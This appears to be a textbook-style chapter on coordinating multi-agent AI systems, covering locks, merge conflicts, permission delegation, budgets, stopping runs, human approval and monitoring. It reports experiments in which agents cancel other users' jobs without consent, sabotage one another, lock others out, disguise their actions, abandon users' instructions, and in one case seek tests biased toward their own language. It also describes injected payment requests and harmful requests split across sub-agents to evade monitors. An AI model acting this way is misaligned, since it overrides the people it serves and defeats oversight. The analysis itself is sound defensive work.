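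A dependency graph implies that two pieces of work with no path between them can run in either order, or at once, with the same results. In the bus run, no path connects A's purchase prices with B's route lengths. But suppose both agents use an online map that allows 100 lookups an hour. B needs 70 to measure the routes, and A needs 50 to find out which manufacturers have a repair shop nearby. If A uses its 50 first, B has only 50 left, and C plans chargers for a list of routes with gaps. An evaluator who traced the gaps back through the dependency graph would not reach A, and one who reran B alone would find that it works.

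### Conflicting edits

Agents that write to the same file can erase each other's work, as C did when it erased A's price by saving an old copy of the spreadsheet. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists four remedies: letting one session write while the others review, giving each session its own files, giving each its own working copy, or having a person or a separate session merge finished pieces one at a time.

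Letting only one sub-agent write to the files prevents conflicting edits, but the writing then takes as long as it would for one agent. Dividing the files among the sub-agents lets them work in parallel, if it's possible to predict which sub-agent will need which file. This is hardest to predict for files that every part of a program uses, such as a list of settings.

Sub-agents that work on code usually each get a separate working copy. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a coding assistant, creates a new copy for each task and uses a lock so that only one task at a time can merge its changes into the original. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, such copies still share the project's version history, and a user who permanently approves a command in one copy usually approves it in all of them.

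Copies also postpone conflicts until the merge. An agreed merge order prevents a race at that point, but agents that merge later have extra work because they must adapt their changes to everything merged before. Merging also takes time. If the tests after each merge take 15 minutes, merging four changes takes an hour, however quickly the agents wrote them.

Agents can conflict even when they edit different files. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) examined 715 pairs of changes, of which 167 conflicted. In 79 of the conflicting pairs, the two changes had no edited file in common, probably because the agents started from different versions of the program. An agent that starts later has a copy that includes other people's recent edits, which can conflict with the earlier agent's work.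 When the researchers reduced 48 of the 79 pairs to the agents' own edits, all 48 merged cleanly. They could not reach a conclusion about the other 31. Because they stratified their sample, it doesn't show how common such conflicts are. They recommend trying every merge instead of predicting which will fail, since a trial took a median of 0.02 seconds.

A clean merge shows only that the edits fit together as text. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that changes can interfere without overlapping. Suppose A changes its column from prices before tax to prices after tax, while D writes a formula that adds tax to that column. The edits merge cleanly because they touch different cells, but the city's figures now include tax twice. *Claim Plane* proposes that agents declare what they intend to change before they write, so that software can refuse incompatible claims early. This is difficult because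 an agent often discovers what it needs to change only after it has started.

### Locks, duplicated work and waiting in a circle

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something for a time. If A and C each locked the spreadsheet for as long as they worked, C would have to wait until A finished at minute 7, and the city would get its answer at minute 16 instead of minute 14. Locking the sheet only during a save adds almost no delay, but C could still overwrite A's price with an old copy. Version numbers prevent this because the software rejects any save based on an outdated version. C then has to reload the sheet and enter its figures again.

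Locks can also make agents wait for each other in a circle. Suppose the figures are in two files. A locks the price file and waits for the charger file, while C locks the charger file and waits for the price file. Neither can continue, even though the plan contains no cycle.

Such circles of waiting agents cannot form if the locks are numbered and an agent may wait only for a lock with a higher number than any it already holds. In a circle, the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the first number, which is impossible. The drawback is that agents must know early which locks they will need. Locks that expire also break circles, and they free whatever a crashed agent was holding. But a slow agent may still be working when its lock expires, and then two agents can write at the same time.

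*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much locks help by simulating agents that choose tasks from a common pool. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

| Coordination | Completed work that repeats a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

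Locks alone didn't prevent most of the duplication, because they stop two agents from doing a task at the same time but don't stop one from redoing a task another has finished. The agents were simple programs that always respected the locks. Sarkar expects different figures for language models, but the argument for a shared record doesn't depend on the exact figures. Under an orchestrator, the list of assigned tasks can serve as that record, as long as the briefs don't overlap.

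### A flooded queue

Anthropic found an extreme case of overuse in experiments it published in August 2026. Agents had to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, with no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An agent that sends requests more often has a better chance at the next free place, but the number of places stays the same, so all the agents can end up worse off by doing what helps each of them. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. A fixed allowance for each agent would prevent the excess requests, but some capacity would sit idle whenever an agent didn't use its share. A dispatcher could assign places as they became free, but a fault in it would stop every agent. Anthropic suggests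 a forum where agents agree on rules, and cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

### Searching for flaws together

Sharing can also help. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own machine, but all could post to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

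With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. In the core code alone, the cooperating agents found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the cooperating agents' freedom to choose where to search, which the independent agents could also have been given.

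Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the cooperating agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Together, the two methods found 275 flaws. The cooperating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. The task suits this loose cooperation because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't harm the other agents' searches.

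### Building a game together

Parts of a computer program depend on one another much more closely. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. It tested five Claude models with three sets of instructions. One only told the agents to form teams, another specified the kinds of team, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

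The models differed more in how they worked together. Anthropic recorded the share of proposed changes that the team merged, and a measure of code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, this is the proportion that others wrote, averaged over files with more weight on those the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another would score

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

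A score of zero means that it shared no files with anyone.

In Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as the team grew. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. Agents edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 teams combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

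A high merge rate alone is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, because agents can achieve it by avoiding each other. The quality of the games doesn't show that either approach is better, since even the teams that merged nearly everything produced a game nobody would want to play.

### One agent per user

Agents that share a system may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in four simulated environments with 77 scenarios. In each, it compared a coordinator (a single agent that serves all the users) with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. It also tested silent teams, whose agents can't send messages.

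The table gives results for the two Claude models. The figures for the token budget and the merge queue are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving another patient stranded. For group bookings, they are the percentage of runs that honoured a particular user's request.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
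| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic calendar, facts in several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group orders and trips | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

**Token budget.** Researchers' jobs run overnight on a budget that cannot cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and use 320,000 tokens a minute in total. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about 312 minutes, and almost nothing finishes because most jobs need 900 minutes. To prevent this, somebody has to cancel about two-thirds of the work early. Silent teams reached 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

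Messages helped, but many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents could also cancel or shrink other users' jobs. The GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the measure of group success rewards behaviour that the affected users would probably object to.

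Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. This improved results at every team size. Teams whose lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users. But every lead was told to spend the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was only told to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the same instruction might have done as well.

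**Merge queue.** Four agents must each repair a change to a program and merge it before a deadline, but they share one or two test machines. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 are available. The teams usually failed to put the most valuable changes first. In this scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the result from 65 to 38 per cent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 for Sonnet 5. When the lead and the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last change at once, the teams reached 95 and 96 per cent, though in only five runs per model.

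**Clinic.** Each caller has an agent that can book appointments in a full calendar. To fit in an urgent patient, the agent has to rebook a patient who has a routine appointment. Agents share patient notes, and for four of the five models tested, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could. Opus 5's main problem was failing to act on information it had. In 80 per cent of the cases that the team missed when the facts came in several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day.

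Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5 with instructions to look for a routine appointment to move, act on news from relatives and book before ending the call. Both results are better than the coordinator's, although the coordinator again did not get the new instructions. Paliskara and colleagues had also selected scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well, which favours the coordinator in the original comparison.

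**Group orders and trips.** Agents fill a shared food order or split the cost of a booking. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease wants two inexpensive side dishes so that his colleagues can spend more on their own dinners. The agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the user's request in 94 to 99 per cent of completed cases, but had it in context in only 47 to 67 per cent. In the other cases where the request had been sent, it was still waiting when the agent committed everyone to the purchase.

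The successful fix was a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73 per cent of reruns of failed cases succeeded with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when nothing was changed. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. House rules against checking out early or changing other people's items helped, but agents still made over 90 per cent of their harmful changes to others' items before hearing from the owner's agent.

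Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios, all except those for the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. An Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens when it runs each scenario once, so few researchers will be able to repeat the experiments at full size.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested a case where, unlike in the scenarios above, users can't compromise. Three copies of a model each had four hours to rewrite the same server program, but each had to use a different programming language. At first, none of them had any information about the others.

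All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and classified each conflict by whether one agent won by force (for instance, by locking the others out), two gave up, or all three agreed to a truce.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most runs ended within two hours. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, but in some Mythos runs one agent first locked out the others and later reversed this.

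Agents can also call a truce without consulting the people who should make the decision. Some groups cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

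### Shared resources or different aims

Much of the trouble in these experiments would remain if all the agents worked for one person. Messages could still arrive after checkout, and an agent saving an old copy of a spreadsheet could still erase another agent's figures. The merge queue experiment partly tests how much the users' different aims matter. In one version, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to treat the four changes as a single release and agree on an order by value. Averaged over the three scenarios, this raised the result only from 81 to 84 per cent for Opus 5 and from 78 to 80 per cent for Sonnet 5. Giving the agents the release manager's order raised it to 96 per cent for Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Sonnet 5. For Opus 5 at least, a common aim helped little unless someone also set the priorities.

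Separate copies would not have settled the conflict over programming languages. All three agents could have finished their versions, but the server could run only one. Locks and merge orders can't resolve that, so someone with authority over all three agents has to choose.

An orchestrator is well placed to make such choices because its sub-agents all work on the same user's task. It can divide a budget, name one writer for each file and cancel the least useful work. The experiments with a lead, which are the closest comparison, suggest that this authority helps only if the orchestrator has information about what matters most to the user. If the city cares more about the depot than about an exact purchase price, the orchestrator needs that information before A and B compete for map lookups.

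A careless orchestrator can also create incompatible aims by itself. Suppose it tells A to keep all prices in the spreadsheet before tax and tells C to keep them after tax. By default, neither sub-agent is given the other's instructions, so each will treat the other's edits as errors and reverse them. The orchestrator can prevent this by stating in each brief who else may change the sheet and asking for a report if the figures change unexpectedly. But if the city's transport and finance departments each start their own orchestrator on the same spreadsheet, neither orchestrator can overrule the other, and a person who can decide for both departments has to settle the dispute.

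## Permissions, budgets and stopping in a tree of agents

An orchestrator can settle a dispute between its sub-agents only because a person has given it authority over the whole task. Suppose the city's transport manager gives the orchestrator access to the bus department's records, permission to search the web and $100 to spend. The orchestrator has to pass some of this on, since sub-agent B can't measure the routes without the timetables. Each sub-agent needs enough access and money for its job, but the team as a whole has to stay within what the manager allowed.

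### Passing permissions down the tree

The basic rule is that a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of those of the agent that started it. If P(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take, then for every parent p and child c in the spawn tree

P(c) ⊆ P(p)

Applying the rule at every edge keeps all the agents within the orchestrator's permissions, however deep the tree is. It also prevents a workaround that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, in which an agent that is not permitted to take an action launches another agent to take it.

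Most sub-agents should get far fewer permissions than the rule allows. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists overly broad permissions as a threat, because an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can then do damage well beyond that sub-agent's task. B only needs to read the timetables, so it shouldn't be able to change them even if the orchestrator can.

Software can enforce the rule through credentials, the data a program presents to a service to prove that it may do something. The easiest method is to let every sub-agent use the manager's credential, but then a service can't tell a sub-agent from the manager, and every sub-agent can do everything the manager can. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply the OAuth 2.0 standard to agents unchanged end up with either shared credentials or broad permanent keys. OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that authority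 passes only once, from one client to one server. In the bus run, authority passes three times to get from the manager to C's helper E.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the user signs the third, which states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A service accepts the third token only if it refers to valid versions of the other two.

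For later steps in the chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens based on macaroons, according to *AIP* (2026). A macaroon is a credential that its holder can narrow but not widen. Let K be a secret key that belongs to the service guarding the records, and let H be a function that combines a key with a phrase so that nobody can work back from the result to the key:

s₀ = H(K, "bus records")

s₁ = H(s₀, "read only")

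s₂ = H(s₁, "timetables only")

The orchestrator holds s₀, calculates s₁ and s₂, and gives B the three phrases and s₂. When B requests a file, the service recalculates s₂ from K and the phrases, and checks that the request obeys both restrictions. To drop "timetables only", B would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. B could still add a restriction for its own helper without asking the service, whereas under OAuth only the server that issues credentials can narrow them.

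A restriction in a macaroon survives any number of handoffs, whereas agents that summarise a brief often weaken or drop restrictions. But the restriction has to be something a service can test, such as "timetables only" rather than "don't annoy the suppliers". Macaroons also work best within one organisation, because any service that can check a macaroon has the key to make one.

### The confused deputy

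A confused deputy is a program that uses its own wide permissions for someone who lacks them. If R is the set of permitted pairs of actor and target, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent reaching a target when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent that can for everyone's salary.

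The subset rule doesn't prevent this in a tree of agents, because it limits the permissions an agent passes down in a brief but not the requests a sub-agent can pass back up in its report. Suppose the orchestrator may pay small deposits and A may only read web pages. A reads on a manufacturer's page that buyers must pay a deposit today to keep the advertised price, and repeats this in its report. The orchestrator then pays. The city has paid a deposit because of a request on a web page, even though A's permissions are a subset of the orchestrator's, as the rule requires.

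An orchestrator can also fail to pass a restriction on to a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment goes through because the credential is valid. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

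One remedy is to allow an action only if every agent involved in the request may perform it. This would block the deposit, which is not in P(A) ∩ P(orchestrator). But the rule is often too strict, because a specialist sub-agent is useful when it can do something the others can't. It is also hard to apply, since A's influence on the payment exists only as text in the orchestrator's context. A more practical remedy is to narrow the permission itself. If the manager allows only one deposit of up to $500 to a supplier on her list, a misleading web page can do only limited harm.

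Separate permissions can also combine in ways nobody intended. Suppose agent A may read confidential price quotes but not send messages, while agent B may write to bus operators but not read the quotes. If the orchestrator copies A's figures into B's brief, B can send them outside the city without exceeding its permissions.

### What software enforces and what prompts only request

Product settings often mix limits that software enforces with instructions that a model may ignore. The table gives examples from Claude Code, based on the documentation cited earlier and Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*.

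| Limit | What happens if the model ignores it |
| :- | :- |
| The brief tells a sub-agent not to change anything | The sub-agent can still use any writing tool it has |
| The sub-agent's tool list leaves out editing tools | It can't call them, but it may still be able to change files from the command line |
| A script checks each database command before it runs | The script blocks commands with words such as DELETE |
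| A prompt tells Claude Opus 5 not to delegate unless asked | Opus 5 can still delegate |
| The developer limits depth, concurrency or spending | The software refuses to start another sub-agent once a limit applies |
| A sub-agent's report claims that the user approved an action | The action still has to pass the usual permission checks |

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* notes that when a tool call is refused, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. Blocking one tool is therefore not enough to prevent an action if another available tool has the same effect.

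Claude Code also departs from the subset rule in some cases. A sub-agent's definition can connect it to an outside service that the main conversation can't use, or let it edit files without asking when the main conversation has to ask. The user or organisation that supplied the definition granted these permissions, but they still allow the sub-agent to do more than its parent. An orchestrator that can start such a sub-agent could therefore use it as a deputy to do things the orchestrator isn't allowed to do itself.

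Inheritance can also make a sub-agent less restricted than its developer intended. When the main conversation skips permission prompts, Anthropic makes every sub-agent skip them too, even if its definition specifies a stricter mode. To restrict a sub-agent in that case, the developer has to remove tools or add rules that deny particular actions. In OpenAI's Codex, sub-agents inherit the sandbox, which limits the files and network they can reach. A sub-agent's definition can also specify its own sandbox setting.

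### Responsibility along the chain

If E sends a supplier the wrong order, responsibility could lie with E, which wrote the message, C, which briefed E, the orchestrator, which started C, or the manager, who authorised the task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains can obscure who is morally and legally responsible. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a person carries out without question. If the agents in a chain have wide zones, each may pass on a slightly wrong instruction because nothing in it is clearly forbidden.

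*Delegation Without Trust* requires every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. A record of these grants helps to find where a permission became too wide. If the orchestrator gave C permission to draft orders and C gave E permission to send them, the mistake happened when C briefed E. Software that enforced the subset rule would have rejected that grant.

The record alone can't establish who is responsible, because an agent may have valid permission for a foolish action. If the manager did authorise orders and C gave E the wrong quantity, every credential is still valid. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person even when no rule forbids them. That would catch some of these mistakes, but agents that question every request would lose much of the time that delegation saves.

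### A budget for the whole tree

A manager can give four sub-agents the same permission without widening it, but giving each the same allowance quadruples the total. Suppose the manager's $100 is for the sub-agents alone. If each may spend $30, together they can spend $120 without any of them breaking its own limit. Limits of $25 keep the total to $100, but may stop a sub-agent that needs more while others have money left.

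Suppose A needs $15, B $10, C $40 and D $20, a total of $85.

| Arrangement | Most the team can spend | C needs $40 | A gets stuck in a loop |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| $30 each | $120 | C stops at $30 | A stops at $30 |
| $25 each | $100 | C stops at $25 | A stops at $25 |
| Common account of $100 | $100 | C can finish | A can spend everything |
| Common account, at most $45 each | $100 | C can finish | A stops at $45 |

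In Docker's agent software, agents that share a named budget draw on one account. If each had its own copy, according to the software's documentation, *Budget*, a run could multiply its spending by starting more sub-agents. Developers can still give agents separate budgets or apply several budgets to one agent at once, as in the last row of the table.

When sub-agents share one budget, those that spend first can leave too little for the others. If A wastes $45 and B and C spend $50 between them, only $5 remains for D, and the other reports are of little use without D's total. The orchestrator should therefore reserve D's $20 from the start. Fixed shares can also work if sub-agents return what they don't use. If each starts with $25, B can return $15 when it finishes at minute 5, which gives C the $40 it needs.

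A helper's allowance has to come out of its parent's. If C starts E with a new $25, the team's limit rises to $125. The team stays within its original limit if each agent's own spending, plus the allowances it gives its helpers, never exceeds its own allowance. For example, C could keep $30 of its $40 and give E $10. The same rule keeps each branch of the tree within the allowance of the agent at its top.

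In Claude Code's developer kit, a spending cap includes sub-agents' spending, but there is no cap by default. Anthropic's *cost tracking* explains that the cap covers only the current call, so when a developer resumes a session, its earlier spending doesn't count. Docker counts across a whole session but keeps the count in memory, so restarting the server resets it. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes counting at a gateway that forwards agents' calls to models and groups the calls by an identifier. A budget covers the whole tree only if every sub-agent uses the same identifier.

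Docker checks its limits between turns, so a turn in progress can take the total over the limit even when the count is correct. If four sub-agents each have a $2 turn in progress when spending reaches a $100 limit, the bill could approach $108. Software could prevent this by deducting each turn's maximum cost from the budget before the turn starts and refunding any unspent amount afterward, but some of the budget would then go unused while turns are running.

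Docker's time limit counts the team's total working time, so a developer who wants the bus answer within 15 minutes needs a limit on elapsed time instead.

### Limits on depth and number

Limits on the number of sub-agents have the same problem. If each agent may start four others and the tree may have three layers below the orchestrator, the tree can contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents. A fourth layer raises this to 340.

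Claude Code's limit of 20 sub-agents running at once is shared across the tree, but it doesn't limit the total number started. If each sub-agent runs for five minutes and is immediately replaced, 240 can run in an hour. Resuming a finished sub-agent takes a slot without checking whether one is free, so more than 20 can run at once. Only a spending cap covers all the sub-agents, including replacements and resumed ones.

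When all the places are full, Claude Code refuses to start a new sub-agent and tells the model not to retry. This seems sensible in a tree, because if 20 sub-agents held all the places and each waited for another place to open for a helper, none of them would ever finish.

### Stopping a run

When the manager cancels the task, the cancellation has to reach every agent below the orchestrator in the spawn tree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped "orphaned instances". An orphan can keep spending money and changing files even though nobody is waiting for its report.

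If software lists C's helpers, stops them and only then stops C, C may start another in between. It's safer to block new sub-agents first and then stop those already running. Claude Code does both when a run reaches its spending cap, then ends the run with a result that identifies the cap as the reason. Without that label, someone might mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

A stopped sub-agent may also start again. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can resume a sub-agent it stopped by sending it a message, but the software blocks the message if the user stopped the sub-agent. A sub-agent can also leave a command running in the background after its own turn ends, so stopping everything means stopping programs as well as agents.

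Short-lived credentials are a backup for when an order doesn't arrive. If a credential lasts five minutes and only the parent can renew it, an orphan loses access within five minutes of the parent stopping. The orphan may still use tokens unless its access to the model expires too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends that withdrawing a permission interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start can't catch a later change.

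An immediate stop can leave a file half-written or an order half-placed. Docker waits for a running model call or tool to finish before enforcing a time limit, which avoids some of this damage but delays the stop. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish urgent cases, such as a harmful action by a sub-agent, from those that leave time to make other arrangements. Urgent cases need a response planned in advance.

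### Undoing work

The dependency graph determines which work must be undone. C, D and the answer all need to be redone if B's route lengths are wrong, although B started none of them. The next table includes E, the helper that gives C the electricity tariff.

| Agent | Stopping it also stops | If its report is wrong, also redo |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A | – | D, answer |
| B | – | C, D, answer |
| C | E | D, answer |
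| D | – | Answer |
| E | – | C, D, answer |

The difference is clearest in C and E, where an order to stop passes down from C to E, but an error in E's report passes up to C and on to everything that used C's figures. If the orchestrator finds B's error at minute 8, while C is still working, it should stop C as well, because C is spending money on a result nobody can use. B has no authority to stop C, so the orchestrator has to do it.

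Software that records only the spawn tree can therefore cancel a run but can't determine what to repeat, because that also requires a record of which reports went into which briefs. If C works in its own copy of the files, the orchestrator can discard that copy and lose nothing else. Once C's changes are in the shared version, the orchestrator also has to find every agent that has read them.

Some actions can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to someone outside the organisation. They contrast these with drafting an email or flagging a database entry, and recommend stricter lines of liability and authority for the irreversible actions. A later action can sometimes repair part of the damage. For instance, the city could ask the electricity company to cancel an application, but it might not get the fee back.

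If actions depend on one another, it usually makes sense to reverse the last one first. Suppose C reserves a grid connection and D then pays a builder to prepare the site for it. The city should cancel the building work before it gives up the connection, or the builder may dig up a depot for a connection the city no longer has.

### Where human approval belongs

Human approval is most useful just before an irreversible action, once the information behind it is available. Suppose the electricity company charges a non-refundable fee to reserve a connection. If the manager approves the plan at minute 1, the approval comes before anyone knows how many chargers the depot needs. If C applies as soon as it has a number, D may find a few minutes later that electric buses cost too much. It is better for C to draft the application and for the manager to decide whether to approve it after D reports.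 This delays the application by a few minutes but reduces the risk of paying for a connection the city won't use.

Approval becomes less useful if sub-agents have to request it for every action. If four sub-agents each ask ten times, the manager has 40 requests to read, and she may start accepting them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people become a bottleneck when they have to check long records and keep switching between tasks. Tool lists and spending limits can handle most reversible actions, leaving the manager a few decisions that deserve her attention.

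The person also needs enough context to decide. OpenAI notes that in Codex, a request can come from a sub-agent the user isn't watching. A good request would identify the sub-agent and its task, state the exact action, and give the findings that support it. For example, the manager couldn't judge a $5,000 fee from a request that said only "C wants to send a form".

An approval can cover more than the person intended. In Claude Code, if the user answers one background sub-agent's request with permission for the rest of the session, the permission applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Approving one action at a time is safer for irreversible actions. Developers can also accidentally disable their own approval step by turning on the mode that skips permission prompts, because their approval function then runs for only a few kinds of call. Anthropic advises them to put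 the check in a hook, a script that runs before each tool call.

In Claude Code, no message from an agent counts as the user's approval, so an orchestrator cannot approve its own sub-agents' requests. But the manager's approval depends on the agents' reports. If she approves an application for 12 chargers and B then corrects a route length, 12 may no longer be the right number. Her approval should therefore come after the reports she relied on in the dependency graph, and the orchestrator should ask her again if any of those reports changes before C sends the form.

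## Monitoring a run that no one can read in full

The transport manager can approve a few irreversible actions, but a large run has far more steps than she can follow. Reading a log of a million tokens at 250 words a minute would take her about 50 hours, and a single long-running agent can produce several million tokens. She needs a monitor, a person, program or model that checks what agents do and can raise an alarm. How useful the monitor is depends largely on how much of the run it reads at once and how often it is wrong.

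### Four units of monitoring

A monitor can judge a single step, one agent's trajectory, a subtree (an agent and all the agents below it in the spawn tree), or the whole graph. Larger units take more work to read, but a monitor that judges smaller ones can miss harm that is visible only when several parts are read together.

Suppose C starts a helper, F, to find out when buses stand idle. F copies the drivers' rota, which lists names and shifts. D starts a helper, G, to estimate staff costs, and G copies the sick-leave records, which give dates and reasons but no names. The manager has permitted both copies, and the helpers save them in a shared folder. The rota shows that a colleague replaced one driver from 3 to 14 March, and the leave records show that a driver was having cancer treatment on exactly those dates. Anyone with both tables can tell which driver was being treated for cancer.

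| Unit | What the monitor reads | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Step | G opens the leave records, as permitted | Everything else the run has opened |
| Trajectory | All of F's work, or all of G's | The other table |
| Subtree | C with its helpers, or D with its helper | The match, because F and G have different parents |
| Whole graph | Both tables and the shared folder | Matches with records from other runs |

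*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies leaks in which someone combines harmless answers from several agents into private information. An orchestrator can also split a harmful request among sub-agents so that none of their trajectories reveals it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor reading each trajectory alone is then no more able to detect the request than one reading a single agent's messages one by one. The paper's formal model merges all the trajectories in chronological order, so each internal message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. If another company runs some of the agents, the merged record omits everything those agents do except the messages they exchange with the rest.

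The match can still be hard to find after the trajectories are merged, because F's and G's steps may be thousands of lines apart and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. Extra text can also make a monitor less accurate. In a test by Duan and colleagues on runs with inserted mistakes, one program picked out the likely faulty step and a simple classifier then named the kind of error. Together they identified the agent, step and kind of error correctly in 77.5 per cent of runs when the classifier read only that step, and in 69.3 per cent when it read the whole log.

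For the rota and the leave records, a fixed rule would work better than a general search. The city could label both tables as staff records and have software raise an alarm when any agent opens the two together. But somebody has to think of the combination in advance, and the software needs a record of which tables each agent opened.

### What a log must contain

An investigator who wants to rebuild all three graphs of a run needs at least these entries:

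| Entry | Example | What it makes possible |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identity of the agent and the run | C's second run | Separating it from C's first run |
| Parent | D started G | Drawing the spawn tree |
| Brief | The text D sent to G | Finding a restriction that D left out |
| Sources of each input | The version of the leave table that G opened | Drawing the dependency graph |
| Outside effects | G saved a table in the shared folder | Finding channels nobody planned |
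| Time of each action | 10:42:07 | Putting parallel actions in order |

Existing tracing standards cover part of this list. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, records each piece of work as a span with an identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent span. The parent identifiers are enough to rebuild the spawn tree. A span can also have links to other spans, so a developer could record that C's work used B's report. But the software has to add each link explicitly, and the trace doesn't show when one is missing. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI make the text of prompts and replies optional, so a trace can follow the standard and still leave out every brief.

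Even a complete list of inputs is only a starting point for the dependency graph, because a reader can't tell from a log whether C used what it opened.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several agents update a shared store at the same time, the audit trail may show that the store changed without showing which agent changed it. A second, independent record can help, especially if an agent might be able to alter the first. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares monitors that read agents' tool calls with detectors that read the operating system's own record of what programs did.

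A full log also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who can search it can identify the driver by combining its rota and leave records.

### A small error rate and a large team

Suppose a monitor reads each trajectory separately and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with n agents is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

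The last column of the table gives the error rate the monitor would need to flag only 1 per cent of harmless runs.

| Agents | Harmless runs flagged | Error rate needed |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.001% |

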